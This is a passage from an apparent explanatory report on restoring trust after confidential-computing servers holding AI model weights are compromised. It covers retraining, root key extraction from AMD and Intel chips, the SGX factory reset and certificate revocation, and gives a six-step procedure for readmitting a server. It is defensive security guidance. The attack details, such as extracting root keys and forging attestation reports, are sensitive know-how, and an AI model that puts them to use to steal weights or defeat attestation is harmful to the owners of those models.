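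Only a model trained from scratch gives the owner a new secret. Its weights are different, and neither D₁ nor any copy of the old file reveals them. The thief may still learn from the old model's architecture or outputs, but would have to steal the new weights separately. Fine-tuning the old model is a weak substitute, because it starts from weights the thief may have and might add little to them.

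The new model is secret only if its keys and weights, including training checkpoints and serving files, never touch the broken platform. For models with dangerous capabilities, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest isolating the weights from the start of pretraining, so that even the owner can't read them directly. An owner who plans to do this after a compromise needs trustworthy hardware before training begins, because switching partway through leaves the earlier checkpoints exposed.

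### Trusting a machine with new keys

Whether a server can receive new keys is a separate question from whether the old weights leaked. An update may make a server safe even if it leaked D₁ in March, and a server may still be vulnerable even if it has never leaked anything.

The firmware has to stop the known attack, and attestation has to show that the server is running that firmware. Requiring the new version also blocks an attestation key stolen before the update, as long as the secret from which the chip derives its keys has never left the chip. That condition rules out any AMD Milan server whose administrator could have extracted this secret, called the root seed.

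Root keys can be extracted from some Intel chips too. According to Unmitigated Risk, a researcher named Ermolov extracted a root SGX key from the fuses of Intel's Gemini Lake processors in March 2026, and no patch can replace it. Gemini Lake chips are made for low-power computers, not AI servers, so this doesn't disqualify Intel's Xeons. But it shows why an owner should ask where a chip's oldest secret is stored before relying on newly derived keys.

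Intel servers also have an SGX Factory Reset function. *TEE Anchor* suggests using it when an organisation deploys a machine, to clear platform information that an attacker could later use to forge reports. The server then sets up new platform keys and needs new certificates from Intel. The reset doesn't repair the flaw or revoke the old certificate, so a thief with the old key may still be able to produce reports that pass. The owner should admit only the new certificate and ask Intel to revoke the old one. A list of chip IDs alone may not be enough, because the ID could stay the same after the reset.

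Second-hand processors make the order of these steps important. On Intel's user forum, Elod, in *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, points out that someone could extract a chip's key months or years before selling it. Elod asks whether new keys, a physical audit and a locked enclosure would be enough to restore trust. For a physical attack on an Intel server, a cautious procedure would be:

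1. Move the server to a guarded room and inspect its memory modules, slots and plug-in devices.
2. Install approved firmware from a trusted source.
3. Perform the factory reset and obtain new certificates.
4. Seal the server and record who can open it.
5. Add the new certificate to the release policy and refuse the old one.
6. Release only new data keys to the server.

Resetting the server before moving it could let an attacker at the old site extract the new keys too. The seal has to stay in place because TEE.fail has no firmware fix, and someone with physical access could repeat the attack. If the seal breaks or the records have a gap, the owner should stop releasing keys and start again from the inspection.

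To protect against an attack through the host, the owner needs a working fix or a host administrator it trusts, and preferably both, because sealing the case isn't enough. NIST's advice on recovering from a compromise includes keeping an inventory of all keys and monitoring their replacement. This matters here because one server that still accepts an old certificate, or one model that still uses an old data key, can undo the work on the rest.

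Running a less valuable model on a readmitted server for a few months can reveal faults in the new configuration, but it's a poor test of security. An attacker could wait for the more valuable model, or steal the first one without leaving any sign.
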